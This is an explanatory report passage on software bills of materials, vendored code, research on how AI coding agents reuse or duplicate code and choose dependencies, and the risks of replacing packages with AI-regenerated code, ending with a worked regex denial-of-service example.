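A good record doesn't help much if the developers who wrote it don't share it. This is a particular problem in Python, where many packages contain compiled C libraries, such as the copies of libwebp that were mostly missing from OSV's entry. Pip shows users only the Python package's name.

PEP 770, a standard that Python's packaging community accepted in 2025, reserves a folder called "sboms" among an installed package's information files, where publishers can list these libraries. The publisher of a package that contains libwebp could put an SBOM there listing the library and its version. A scanner on the user's computer could then find libwebp by reading the SBOM, without recognising the library's machine code.

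The standard doesn't require publishers to include an SBOM, and it can't ensure that the contents are correct. The best time to create an SBOM is when a build tool copies a library into the package, because the tool still has access to the original file and may know its version. Publishers who vendor Python code can create one from their own records. For example, pip's vendor.txt already lists the names and versions that an SBOM would need.

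Mageia's proposal for bundled dependencies would use SBOMs across a whole Linux distribution. Packagers would submit them as SPDX files, and the distribution would store them centrally. The SBOMs would also list any flaws that packagers had fixed with local patches.

The wiki's proposal for Go programs is to run Syft on the compiled program and later check the resulting SBOM with another tool, Grype. This should work well for declared modules, because Go programs contain a list of them. The wiki doesn't yet cover how to turn a list of vendored Rust packages into an SPDX file, or when packagers should apply their patches.

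Mageia's scheme would also do little about unrecorded copies made by a program's original developers. The planned script looks for dependencies that the program needs but Mageia hasn't packaged. It wouldn't list a few packlet files mixed into the program's own source code as a missing dependency. Syft failed to find such a file in the test by Reichmann and colleagues.

### How far can a reader trust an SBOM?

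Even for declared packages, the answer depends heavily on the generator. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects from GitHub. They created a fresh lockfile for each project and measured how many of its packages appeared in the SBOM. These are the average results when the generators could see all of a project's lockfiles:

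| Generator | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The JavaScript figures are low mostly because Syft and Trivy deliberately leave out many development dependencies, which are packages that programmers use to build or test a program but don't ship with it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 for development. That is defensible if a customer only wants to know what is in the finished product. However, Syft made this distinction for npm projects but not for the Yarn and pnpm examples the researchers describe. Trivy sometimes removed a development package but left one of that package's own dependencies in the list.

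Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM and gave no warning. For JavaScript, cdxgen tried to install the project and work out the full list of dependencies. For Rust, it only read the manifest and found 3.2% of the packages in the correct form. This study didn't include ORT, which may stop with an error if a lockfile is missing. An error is inconvenient, but it is harder than an empty SBOM to mistake for a product with no dependencies.

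None of these percentages measures copied code. Prado and colleagues scored the generators against lockfiles, so a generator could score 100% while missing every copied library. When cdxgen found some copied libraries, the researchers had to count them as extra entries.

Cdxgen found these libraries, such as a copy of jQuery 3.2.1, by looking for file names that contain a name and a version. The researchers recorded 786 extra entries of this kind in the JavaScript projects. The method is crude, and cdxgen gives its results a confidence score of 0.25, compared with 1.0 for an entry from a lockfile. Some results are wrong, including a supposed package called "for@license". Still, the method suggests an easy way to make copied code more detectable, which is to put the library's name and version in the file name. A generator can identify a library from a name like "htmx-2.0.4.min.js", the kind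 that Gross recommends, but not from "inflate.c".

Prado and colleagues propose that SBOM formats require every generator to record how it found each component. A reader could then tell a declared package from a guess based on a file name. Their figures come from popular projects and particular versions of fast-changing tools, so the exact percentages may soon be out of date.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, used six tools to generate 55,444 SBOMs from 3,287 projects in C and C++, Java, and Python. The tools' average agreement on which packages a project contained ranged from 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the language. Fewer than 20% of the package licences they reported were accurate. The researchers ran the tools in October 2024 and newer versions a year later, and the main problems remained. Some tools' results differed substantially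 from those of their earlier versions.

Two generators can produce different lists because one includes development packages or because they write the same package's name differently, so low agreement doesn't mean that about 90% of the entries are wrong. But a customer with a single SBOM can't easily tell which conventions its generator used.

CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect a product if the SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component, but the evidence doesn't support that conclusion yet. Although an entry from a lockfile is fairly good evidence that a project uses a package, a missing entry is weak evidence that it doesn't, especially for libraries that developers often copy, such as zlib.

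CISA's new fields would at least show the customer which tool the supplier used to generate the SBOM and at what stage. No field records whether anyone looked for copied code, so the customer has to ask the supplier.

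## Do AI coding agents reuse code, copy it or write it again?

Coding agents often write a second version of code that a project already has, even when they have just read the original. They seem to add new packages only occasionally. No published study appears to have measured how often they copy third-party files into a repository, although that figure would matter most for vendored code.

### Four ways to add the same feature

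Suppose the photo-sharing team asks an agent to compress the albums that users download. The team already has a compression function for uploads, and calling it may be the best choice. The agent could also declare packlet as a dependency, copy packlet's files, write the team's function again in another file, or write a new compressor that does what packlet does. All four could pass the same tests, but they leave an auditor with different records.

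| What the agent does | What record it leaves | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Declares a package | An entry in the manifest and lockfile | Compare the version with advisories |
| Copies third-party files | None, unless somebody writes one | Find the original, then look for changes |
| Duplicates the project's own code | The project's history, usually with no link between the two versions | Search for similar functions and fix each one |
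| Rewrites what a library does | The project's history, with no upstream | Review the new code, since no advisory will cover it |

When a project's own code is duplicated, a developer who fixes a bug in one version may not know about the other, even though the team owns both. Duplication can also produce an opaque copy from a well-documented one. If an agent repeats part of "vendor/packlet" in the site's own album code, the team's next packlet update will fix the vendor folder but not the repeated part.

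Researchers use words like "reuse" and "duplication" for several of these behaviours, so a high figure for one can be mistaken for evidence about the others. Most of the good evidence is about agents duplicating a project's own code.

### A test of reuse within a repository

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested whether agents build on code that is already in a repository. Their benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of five tasks, set in five established Python libraries. An agent completes a task, its code stays in the repository, and a new session of the same agent then gets the next task. The researchers ran four models in two harnesses, which made 3,000 turns in total. (A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands.)

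Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the tasks. It traced function calls inside a library, collected a few related functions, and wrote a task with a reference solution that used them. Automatic checks confirmed that the solution called those functions and passed its tests. The task descriptions never name the library's functions, so an agent has to find them. From the second turn on, however, they list the functions the agent wrote earlier and encourage it to reuse them.

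The researchers measured three things:

- **Reuse** is the share of the existing functions in the reference solution that the agent's code also calls. If the reference solution calls four and the agent calls two of them, reuse is 50%.
- **Recall** is the share of those functions whose source code the agent opened during the turn, even if it read only one line.
- **The duplicated-chain rate** is the share of chains in which the agent has so far rewritten at least one existing function instead of calling it.

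Suppose the photo site has a function called make_thumbnail that calls five others, which load, rotate, shrink, sharpen and save a picture. The duplication rule counts an agent's new code as a duplicate if it calls at least four of those five but not make_thumbnail. The rule ignores functions that call fewer than three others. It would also miss a duplicate if the agent had rewritten the five smaller functions too, and it could wrongly count code that calls the original five for a different purpose.

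The share of chains that contained a duplicate rose from 13.8% after the first turn to 50.8% by the fifth. The share of tests that the agents passed barely changed, so a team that looked only at test results would not have noticed the increase in duplicates.

The increase is better evidence that duplicates accumulate when nobody removes them than that agents duplicated code more often as they went on. Once a chain contains a duplicate, it counts for the rest of the test, so the rate can only go up. If every turn had the same 13.8% chance of adding a duplicate, about 52% of chains would have one after five turns (1 − 0.862⁵), almost exactly what the researchers found.

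Reuse of the agents' own functions did get worse. It fell from 83.9% at the second turn to 69.1% at the fifth, although the agents opened nearly all of those functions every time. The decline occurred with every model and harness:

| Model | Harness | Own functions reused, turn 2 | Own functions reused, turn 5 | Chains with a duplicate by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | OpenCode | 93.6% | 83.6% | 25.3% |
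| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | mini-SWE-agent | 92.2% | 79.3% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 83.1% | 69.5% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | 80.9% | 66.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenCode | 77.1% | 65.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | mini-SWE-agent | 77.1% | 69.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | OpenCode | 82.9% | 58.9% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | mini-SWE-agent | 84.2% | 61.3% | 57.3% |

One chain used seaborn, a library for drawing charts. In the fourth turn, DeepSeek's model wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within each group. The fifth task needed the same calculation, and its description listed the function. The agent read the function's full source but rewrote the logic instead of calling it. Its solution passed all ten tests but was 262 lines long, compared with 68 for the reference solution.

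Some of this rewriting may have been sensible, because many of the agents' earlier functions probably had bugs. Agents passed every test in only 28% to 72% of turns, depending on the model and harness. An agent that noticed a bug might write the function again, but the faulty version would remain because the instructions prohibited modifying existing files.

The agents treated the libraries' own functions differently. They opened 83.6% of the relevant ones in the first turn and 35.4% in the fifth, but reuse of these functions fell by only about three percentage points on average. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents were repeating calls they had seen in their own earlier code. An agent may therefore call a library function correctly without having checked in that session what the function does, which is a reason not to treat its use of a vendored library as a review.

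### What helps an agent reuse code

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reminding agents of their earlier work makes them reuse more of it. They ran Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode on three versions of the task descriptions.

| What the description said about earlier turns | Own functions reused | Chains with a duplicate by turn 5 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| A list of the functions and what they do | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
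| The complete source code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

A short list of functions more than doubled reuse, but the complete source code made no difference. One reason could be that the list came with specific encouragement to reuse the functions, while the source code didn't. The experiment can't separate the effect of the list from that of the encouragement.

However, agents that received the list opened about half as many files as agents that were told nothing, and they reused fewer of the library's functions (50.5% against 58.9%). A team might list its vendored libraries in the instructions it gives to agents. An agent would then be more likely to call packlet than to write a second compressor, but it might pay less attention to anything missing from the list.

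RepoReuse doesn't test whether agents copy code from outside a repository. It covers only five Python libraries, and the researchers deliberately chose internal functions that are hard to find. It also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a person new to these libraries would do better.

### Do people duplicate less?

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people across 617 pull requests to crewAI, a popular Python project. For each pull request, the researchers used a model to compare every new function with every function already in the project, and recorded the closest match's similarity score. A score of 1 would mean that the model detected no difference between the two functions. The average was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's.

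This supports the claim that agents duplicate more code, but it comes from a single project. Recording only the closest match also tends to raise the scores of large changes, since a pull request with ten new functions has ten chances to resemble existing code. A score of 0.287 does not mean that 28.7% of the code was redundant.

Huang and colleagues also used a model to classify the emotions in review comments on 3,858 pull requests. Reviewers expressed less anger and disgust towards agents' work than towards people's. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers overlook the redundancy. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer who notices a duplicate can ask politely for its removal.

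*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that maintainers merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes and with no recorded review, compared with 2.9% of people's. In two minutes, a maintainer can see that the tests have passed, but doesn't have time to search the project for an existing function that does the same job as the new code.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by having them repeatedly extend their own programs. It has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and the agents never see the tests. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, then more complicated searches, and so on. An agent whose search code is too specific to Python will have to rewrite or duplicate much of it later.

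The researchers measured "verbosity", the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or structurally duplicate other lines. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of runs. The increase came almost entirely from duplication, which grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while wasteful patterns became only 0.3% more common. In one program, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 handled seven command-line options with seven pairs of identical branches instead of writing one function for all of them.

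On average, 44% of the lines in the agents' programs were verbose, compared with 19% in 473 Python repositories that the researchers used as a human baseline. Only 18 of the repositories scored above the agents' average. However, people did not attempt the same problems. The agents wrote new programs from an empty folder, while many of the repositories had been maintained for years. Orlanski and colleagues also report that verbosity grew about seven times faster in the agents' code, but they compare growth per stage, which always adds a feature, with growth between sampled commits, where a commit may change only one line.

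When the researchers told agents which wasteful patterns to avoid, verbosity at first fell by about 28% to 36% in the three OpenAI models they tested. It still tended to rise as the programs grew, and the best model, GPT 5.5, passed 9.2% of stages with these instructions, down from 14.8% without them. Newer models may do better, but a team can't assume that asking for tidy code will solve the problem or leave the pass rate unchanged.

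### How often do agents add packages?

Two studies of real pull requests looked at how often agents add declared packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a new dependency. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) found that additions made up 45% of agents' dependency changes. The second figure is much higher because it is a share of dependency changes, not of all pull requests.

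The two figures are percentages of different totals. Suppose agents open 1,000 pull requests for the photo site, and 13 of them (1.3%) add one package each. If agents also make 16 updates and removals, then 13 of the 29 dependency changes (45%) are additions.

The raw counts are harder to reconcile. Both studies used AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions in 33,596 agent pull requests, while Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 in a subset of 26,760. The pull requests outside that subset would have to average more than three additions each to explain the gap, so the researchers probably counted additions differently.

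Twist and Zhang checked manifests in four languages but not lockfiles. They found new dependencies in 9 of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, which is surprisingly few for languages whose developers use many small packages. The true share of pull requests that add a package may therefore be higher than 1.3%.

Even if it is accurate, the 1.3% figure isn't evidence that agents write their own replacements for packages. Many pull requests need no new package because they only fix a small bug or change some text. Agents also used packages that projects already had: 21.8% of the pull requests added an import of an external library. When agents added packages, they tended to choose testing and development tools, and 75% of the entries specified a version. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may avoid new packages because they often have trouble installing them.

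Singla and colleagues also checked whether the chosen versions had known vulnerabilities at the time.

| Result | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chose a version with a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| A safe version was available, among those choices | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| The fix needed a major upgrade, among those choices | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed minus vulnerabilities introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

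The difference in the second row is about eight extra vulnerable choices per thousand. The major upgrades may be a bigger problem, since they can break existing code and a team may therefore put off the fix. But scanners can easily find these mistakes because the packages are in the manifest.

The comparison with people is weak because, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge, the two groups may have been doing different work. The people's 6,618 pull requests contained about 63,800 dependency changes, or almost ten each, while the agents' averaged fewer than two. Some people were probably doing large maintenance jobs to replace old packages, which would fix more vulnerabilities than adding a small feature would.

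The projects may differ too. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 285 of 392 repositories each received pull requests from only one agent. If an agent's changes to one of these repositories look bad, the cause could be the agent or the project. A fairer study would give agents and people the same tasks in the same repositories.

Agents also perform differently from one another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared five agents with people and found that maintainers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people. The five agents' combined code was also less likely than people's to contain signs of poor security, such as a written-in password. The pull requests in this study date from December 2024 to July 2025, and AIDev's are from before December 2025, so none of these studies covers the newest agents.

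Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, that would test dependency choices directly. In one example, a project already has a library that can read dates, and an agent fails if it adds another one or writes its own date reader. In another, the agent has to verify a digital signature, and it fails if it writes its own cryptography instead of using an approved library. The benchmark is still a design, but it could show when agents rewrite a library that they should have used. (Some teams ask for such rewrites on purpose, which raises different questions.)

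### GitClear's duplication figures

The most widely quoted figures on duplication come from GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work. Its reports began with Harding (2024), which covered 153 million changed lines. According to GitClear's *AI Research Background*, copied and pasted code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025, while moved code fell from 25% to less than 10%.

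GitClear's latest report, produced with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication is up 81% from its level before AI tools became common, and that moved code is down 70%. About a quarter of commits were AI-assisted.

GitClear counts code as duplicated when five or more meaningful lines in a row are repeated. This catches a pasted function but may also catch harmless repetition, such as the same set-up steps in many tests. It would miss many cases where an agent writes the same logic with different code, as in the seaborn example. GitClear and RepoReuse therefore measure largely different kinds of duplication.

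Moved code is also a doubtful measure of reuse. GitClear reasons that developers move code when they make it reusable by several parts of a program. But if a team writes twice as much new code and moves the same amount as before, the proportion of moved code falls by about half, even though reuse hasn't declined.

For years, GitClear's data also couldn't link duplication to AI directly. The company's slides, LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), cite surveys by Stack Overflow and JetBrains as the source of the yearly AI adoption figures. The older reports therefore show only that duplication rose as AI tools spread. Layoffs, tighter deadlines or a change in which companies used GitClear could also have contributed.

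The newer figure of a quarter of commits can be used to estimate roughly how much more duplication AI would have to cause. If all commits are the same size and developers working without AI duplicate code as often as before, AI-assisted commits would need to duplicate code about 4.2 times as often as the others for total duplication to rise by 81% (0.75 + 0.25 × 4.2 ≈ 1.8). That is possible, but Huang and colleagues found a much smaller difference with their own measure. AI-assisted commits may be larger than others, GitClear may have missed some of them, or part of the increase may have another cause.

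GitClear has measured AI use directly since 2025, through connections to GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. This should produce better evidence, although its research suggests that the heaviest AI users were already unusually productive developers. The company also has a commercial interest in the results, as its *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* offers to produce the same data for readers who run a development team.

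The background page dates the 211 million lines in the 2025 report to 2021–2025, but the download page for GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) dates them to 2020–2024 and mentions projections for 2025. The 18% figure may therefore be partly a forecast. GitClear's series is reasonable evidence that duplication has increased, but it is poor evidence of how much of the increase is due to agents, and it doesn't show how much of the duplicated code came from other projects.

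### Copying from outside the repository

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has counted how much third-party code agents copy into repositories. Without that count, nobody can say whether agents vendor libraries more often than people do, or whether they are better or worse at recording the source.

The closest research is about developers copying skills for agents to use, not about agents copying code. A skill is a set of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent such as Claude Code or Codex can load and run with its user's permissions. Skills have no central registry, and developers share them by copying folders between repositories. In *GitSkills* (2026), a collection of skill files from GitHub, 50.5% of the files were exact copies of another file in the collection.

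*Skill Constellations* (2026) used the history of those files to trace 2,193,119 cases in which a repository adopted a skill. One skill, for web design, reached 972 adopters through 12 generations of copies. The copies almost never changed when their source did, so a security fix would rarely have reached them. This is the same problem that He and colleagues found with vendored libraries. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports that skills circulate without version numbers or lists of dependencies.

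Agents also use tools that connect them to outside services, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,508 repositories of MCP tools with one another, leaving out pairs by the same developer. It used two measures of similarity, one based on shared words and symbols and the other on longer stretches of matching code. Manual checks of 20 of the highest-scoring pairs on each measure found 12 real clones for the first and 17 for the second.

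Kim and colleagues call cloning "pervasive", but only 441 repositories, about 6%, were in a pair that scored at least 80 out of 100 for shared words and symbols. There may be many more clones among less similar pairs. Of the 107,481 pairs that scored between 40 and 60, a sample of 20 included 5 clones. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers had changed many of the copies considerably, so a search for identical files would not find them.

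Current practice suggests that copying may increase. Effect, the project behind a TypeScript library, advises developers to put the source code of outside libraries in their repositories so that agents can read it. It recommends a Git feature called subtree, partly to avoid the extra metadata file that the alternative, submodules, needs. An auditor could use that file to see where the code came from.

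Agents may also make copies easier to maintain. *Entries for July 30, 2026* (2026), a developer's essay, argues that a team can now vendor a library, edit it freely and still take every upstream release. For each update, Git would combine the original copy, the team's version and the new release, and a model would resolve any conflicts. The team must know which release it copied, so this method doesn't help with an opaque copy. The essay gives one developer's view of what is practical and doesn't measure how well the method works.

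Researchers already have most of what they need to measure how often agents copy code. In World of Code, He and colleagues used blob hashes to find copied files. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code and 1,127,201 by GitHub Copilot's agent in the same collection. A study could use the hashes to check which of these commits added a file that already existed in an unrelated project, then compare them with people's commits in the same repositories.

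Such a study would still undercount copied code, because blob hashes miss edited files and agents can easily edit code while fitting it into a project. It would also undercount agents' commits, since looking for only one kind of sign can miss most of them. For Claude Code, combining several methods found about 30 times as many. If researchers mistook the missed commits for people's work, agents and people would look more alike than they are.

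## Is AI-written code a safe replacement for a package?

Some teams now ask agents to replace packages with code written for the project. This is often reasonable for a short, simple function that the team can test thoroughly. It is riskier when the code must handle rare or hostile input, because the project's tests may include little of it and no security advisory will cover the new code.

### The argument for dropping packages

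In February 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known example of replacing a package with AI-written code, and wrote, with a smiley, "Libraries are over, LLMs are the new compiler." His project nanochat, which trains small language models, used a library called torchao to do some of its calculations with 8-bit numbers. He suspected that the job needed much less code. According to gu-log's *Karpathy* (2026), he asked Claude to read torchao's source and write a self-contained file with the same interface. Five minutes later he had 150 lines that passed tests against the original and ran 3% faster.

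According to nanochat's documentation page *fp8 training*, this file replaced about 2,000 lines of torchao code. The file is shorter partly because it supports only one of two methods for scaling numbers. Anyone who wants the other method, which is slower but more accurate, still needs torchao. The file also won't receive any security fixes that torchao's maintainers make later, a risk that gu-log's article acknowledges.

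A month later Karpathy made a security argument for the same practice. On 24 March, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling many companies' AI models. King of Computer Media's *Karpathy Issues Stern Warning* (2026) reproduces the start of his post, in which he calls the attack "software horror". *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* quotes him advising developers to "yoink" simple functions with a language model instead of installing a large library, and *PyPI supply chain attack via litellm and the dependency risk problem* also reports this preference. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM again in October.

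Other developers care more about the work that packages create. Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask web framework, wrote that he dreads Dependabot's pull requests and that a few lines of your own code can replace thousands of lines of other people's. In zwischenzugs' *Reinventing The Wheel, Now At A Bargain Price!*, a software engineer describes a friend in the defence industry who has to complete a lot of paperwork to add a library, and more whenever someone finds a flaw in it. The friend needed only a small part of a large library, so he had a language model rewrite that part. According to Pointers Gone Wild's *Dependencies are a Liability* (2026), installing LangChain, a popular Python package for building AI applications, brings in about 267 packages.

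A looser practice is easy to confuse with regeneration. chris.eidhof.nl's *Integrating Dependencies into LLM-Assisted Projects* describes a developer who pastes a dependency's files into his project and adjusts them as needed. This produces an opaque copy unless somebody records the source. Karpathy's agent wrote a new file, but an agent that has just read a library may repeat parts of it, so the boundary isn't sharp. (Whether the library's licence still applies is a separate question.)

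### Regenerating only what a project uses

Singla and Davis (2026), at Purdue University, needed to convert mathematical formulas from one format to another. Adding an existing converter would have meant checking its licence and installing Java on their servers, so they had Claude write one instead. Claude wrote 1,400 lines of code and 1,500 lines of tests in an hour, and the converter worked on their sample files at the first attempt.

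They then tested the idea on packages that projects already used. Their replacements don't have to match the whole package. The requirement is:

π_O(L) ≡ π_O(P)

P is the package and L is the local replacement. O is the way one repository uses the package, including its calls, inputs, settings and tests, and π_O means "keep only the behaviour that appears in O". If the photo-sharing site only uses packlet to compress files, a replacement that can't decompress them would still meet the requirement.

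The researchers chose nine JavaScript and TypeScript packages and, for each one, found 20 repositories that used it, making 180 package-repository pairs. Every repository had to build cleanly and pass its own checks, including tests and linters (tools that look for mistakes and poor style). An agent running Claude Opus then found each place where the project's own code used the package, wrote a local replacement, removed the package from the manifest and tried to fix any failures.

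| Package | What it does | Checks failed afterwards | Pairs with no failures | Exports before | Average exports after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoid | Generates random identifiers | 0 of 2,118 | 20 of 20 | 5 | 1.4 |
| zod | Checks that data has the expected form | 0 of 7,993 | 20 of 20 | 236 | 4.1 |
| chalk | Styles text in a terminal | 1 of 4,716 | 19 of 20 | 64 | 5.0 |
| change-case | Converts names between styles | 37 of 20,917 | 19 of 20 | 14 | 0.4 |
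| axios | Sends web requests | 4 of 7,513 | 18 of 20 | 33 | 6.4 |
| express | Runs web servers | 6 of 1,170 | 18 of 20 | 11 | 3.2 |
| postcss | Transforms stylesheets | 3 of 2,292 | 18 of 20 | 25 | 1.0 |
| semver | Reads and compares version numbers | 2 of 5,111 | 18 of 20 | 45 | 9.8 |
| lodash | Provides general utilities | 104 of 12,804 | 16 of 20 | 306 | 19.4 |

Overall, 99.8% of the 64,634 checks still passed, but many of them probably never used the package, so they would have passed whatever the agent wrote. The results per pair are more useful to a team considering a replacement. No checks failed in 166 of the 180 pairs, but in the other 14, about one in thirteen, the replacement broke something that the project tested.

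Exports are the functions and other items that a package makes available to outside code. Their average number fell by 93%, from 82.1 to 5.6. Lodash and zod dominate this figure because they have by far the most exports. The average of the nine separate reductions is 87%. Either way, most projects used only a small part of what they had installed. But a count of exports doesn't measure how much exploitable code is left, since a single function can contain a serious flaw.

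Removing a package from a project's own code also doesn't always remove it from the project. If the photo site stops using lodash but another of its packages still needs it, the package manager will keep installing lodash, and a malicious release could still reach the site. A team should check that the package is no longer in the lockfile before treating the risk as gone.

### Why passing tests isn't enough

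The formal requirement covers everything a repository does with a package, including when people use the finished program, but the experiment could check only the behavior that the tests exercised. The agent could also see those tests and revise its code until they passed, so they weren't an independent check.

A project's tests usually describe the behaviour of its packages poorly. Developers who use semver, for example, assume that it reads version numbers correctly and write tests for their own code. Singla and Davis point out that this is tolerable while the upstream package defines correct behaviour, but that a local replacement needs stronger evidence.

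Tests can miss a lot, even for nanoid and zod, the two packages with perfect results. One published replacement for nanoid builds a 21-character identifier from a secure source of random numbers. If the agent had used JavaScript's Math.random instead, the identifiers would have had the same length and characters, and most tests would have passed. But Math.random isn't designed to be unpredictable, so an attacker might be able to guess the address of, say, a private photo album. Projects often use zod to reject bad data from outside, and a replacement that omitted one rule would fail its tests only if one of them used data that broke that rule.

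The 14 failures involved unusual cases more than ordinary use. Some replacements mishandled semver's rules for prerelease versions or lodash's copying of nested data. Others created objects that looked right but failed a check on their type, or didn't fit the way express and axios connect with other code. The tests caught all of these, but a project with weaker tests would have accepted some. The study left out repositories without usable checks.

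### Lexo

Lamprou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Lexo*, regenerate whole packages for a different reason, which is to get rid of malicious code that an attacker has hidden in them. Their system works on one function at a time:

1. A language model reads the function's source and writes inputs that should exercise all of it.
2. Lexo runs the original function on those inputs in isolation and records the outputs. If some lines haven't run, it requests more inputs, for up to three rounds.
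3. The model receives the recorded pairs of inputs and outputs without the source. It describes an algorithm in ordinary language and then turns this into code.
4. Lexo runs the new code on the same inputs and allows up to three revisions if the outputs differ.
5. If the package's developers wrote tests, the new code has to pass those too.

The third step removes the malicious code. A pair can record that a function returned 7 when given 3 and 4, but not that it also sent a password to a stranger's server, so the model has no malicious code to copy.

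The researchers tried this on flatmap-stream, the package that the event-stream attacker used to steal Bitcoin. Lexo produced 13 pairs, which covered 74% of the code, and the malicious part never ran because it needed the Copay wallet. The new version passed all five of event-stream's tests, and producing it took a little over ten minutes and cost about $0.10. Lexo also succeeded on the other packages in a set of ten, some from real incidents and some that the researchers wrote as harder tests.

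Simply asking a model to clean up the source was less reliable. In one of the harder tests, a text-padding function also downloaded code from a web address and ran it. GPT-5 mini treated the download as normal and left it in. Karpathy's method has the same weakness, because his agent reads the library's source. The method protects a project from later malicious releases, but an agent could copy malicious code already in the source.

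Lexo often failed to reproduce what packages are supposed to do. It fully succeeded on 86 of 147 harmless packages (59%). Of the other replacements, 43 didn't match the recorded pairs, and 18 matched every pair but failed the developers' tests.

Those 18 replacements are the best evidence here about how far to trust generated tests. Of the 104 replacements that looked correct on Lexo's own examples, 17% got something wrong that the package's developers had tested. The rate may be lower for newer models, or for agents that can read the source and see its special cases. But a project that regenerates part of a package usually has only its own tests, not the developers' tests that caught these errors. The team could download the package's tests and run the ones for the functions it uses.

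Lexo is also limited to small, self-contained functions, typically up to about 150 lines long. It rejects code that uses the network, reads files or checks the time, so it couldn't replace axios or express. It succeeded on five of 17 text-processing packages, while Harp, an older system designed for such packages, succeeded on 14.

Lexo also reproduces errors in the original package's outputs. If an attacker's change or an accidental bug made a version parser report an unsafe version as safe, the recorded pairs would contain the wrong output and the new code would repeat it. Lamprou and colleagues call the new code "vulnerability-free", which is too strong for a method that treats the original's outputs as correct.

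### An advisory appears a year later

Suppose the photo-sharing site lets outside developers publish filters. Each filter states which versions of the site it works with, such as "^1.4.0", and the site reads these ranges with an invented package, verparse. In December 2025 an agent replaces verparse 3.1.0 with 70 lines of local code, and all the tests pass. A year later, verparse's maintainers publish an advisory warning that in versions before 3.1.4, a range with a very long run of spaces can freeze the program.

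The flaw is in the step that removes spaces from the end of a range. Verparse does this with a search pattern that matches one or more spaces followed by the end of the text. If an attacker sends n spaces followed by a letter, the search starts at the first space, reads as far as the letter and fails. It then repeats this from the second space, and so on, reading about n(n + 1)/2 characters in total, or roughly 5 billion for 100,000 spaces. That can keep a server busy for seconds while other users wait.

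The agent could have written this step in any of these ways:

```js
const clean = range.replace(/\s+$/, ""); // A: verparse's pattern
const clean = range.trimEnd();           // B: JavaScript's own function
const clean = range;                     // C: no trimming at all
```

Version A has the flaw. Version B gives the same answer without the repeated searching. Version C also avoids the problem at this step, but it might reject a harmless range that ends in a space. If every range in the site's tests looks like "^1.4.0", all three versions pass.

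A scanner would be silent about all three as well, because verparse is no longer in the manifest or lockfile. The team might notice the advisory some other way, but would then need to know several things:

| What the team needs to know | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which package and version the code replaced | Otherwise nobody has a reason to connect the advisory with these 70 lines |
| Which of the package's functions it replaced | The flaw may be in a function that the site never used |
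| What the agent read before writing | An agent that read verparse's source is more likely to have repeated the pattern |
| What has changed since | Somebody may have removed the flaw or introduced it |
| Who can supply the input | A range from any filter developer is more dangerous than one from the team's own settings |

The team can work out the last two from the code and its history. The others are easy to write down when the package is replaced but hard to reconstruct a year later, which is why Singla and Davis want every regenerated component to have a record of its origin. Somebody still has to check the code, even if the record is complete. The quickest test is to run the local version on the advisory's example with a time limit. If it freezes, it has the flaw, but even if it finishes, the team should read the relevant lines, because a slightly different input might still make it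 freeze.

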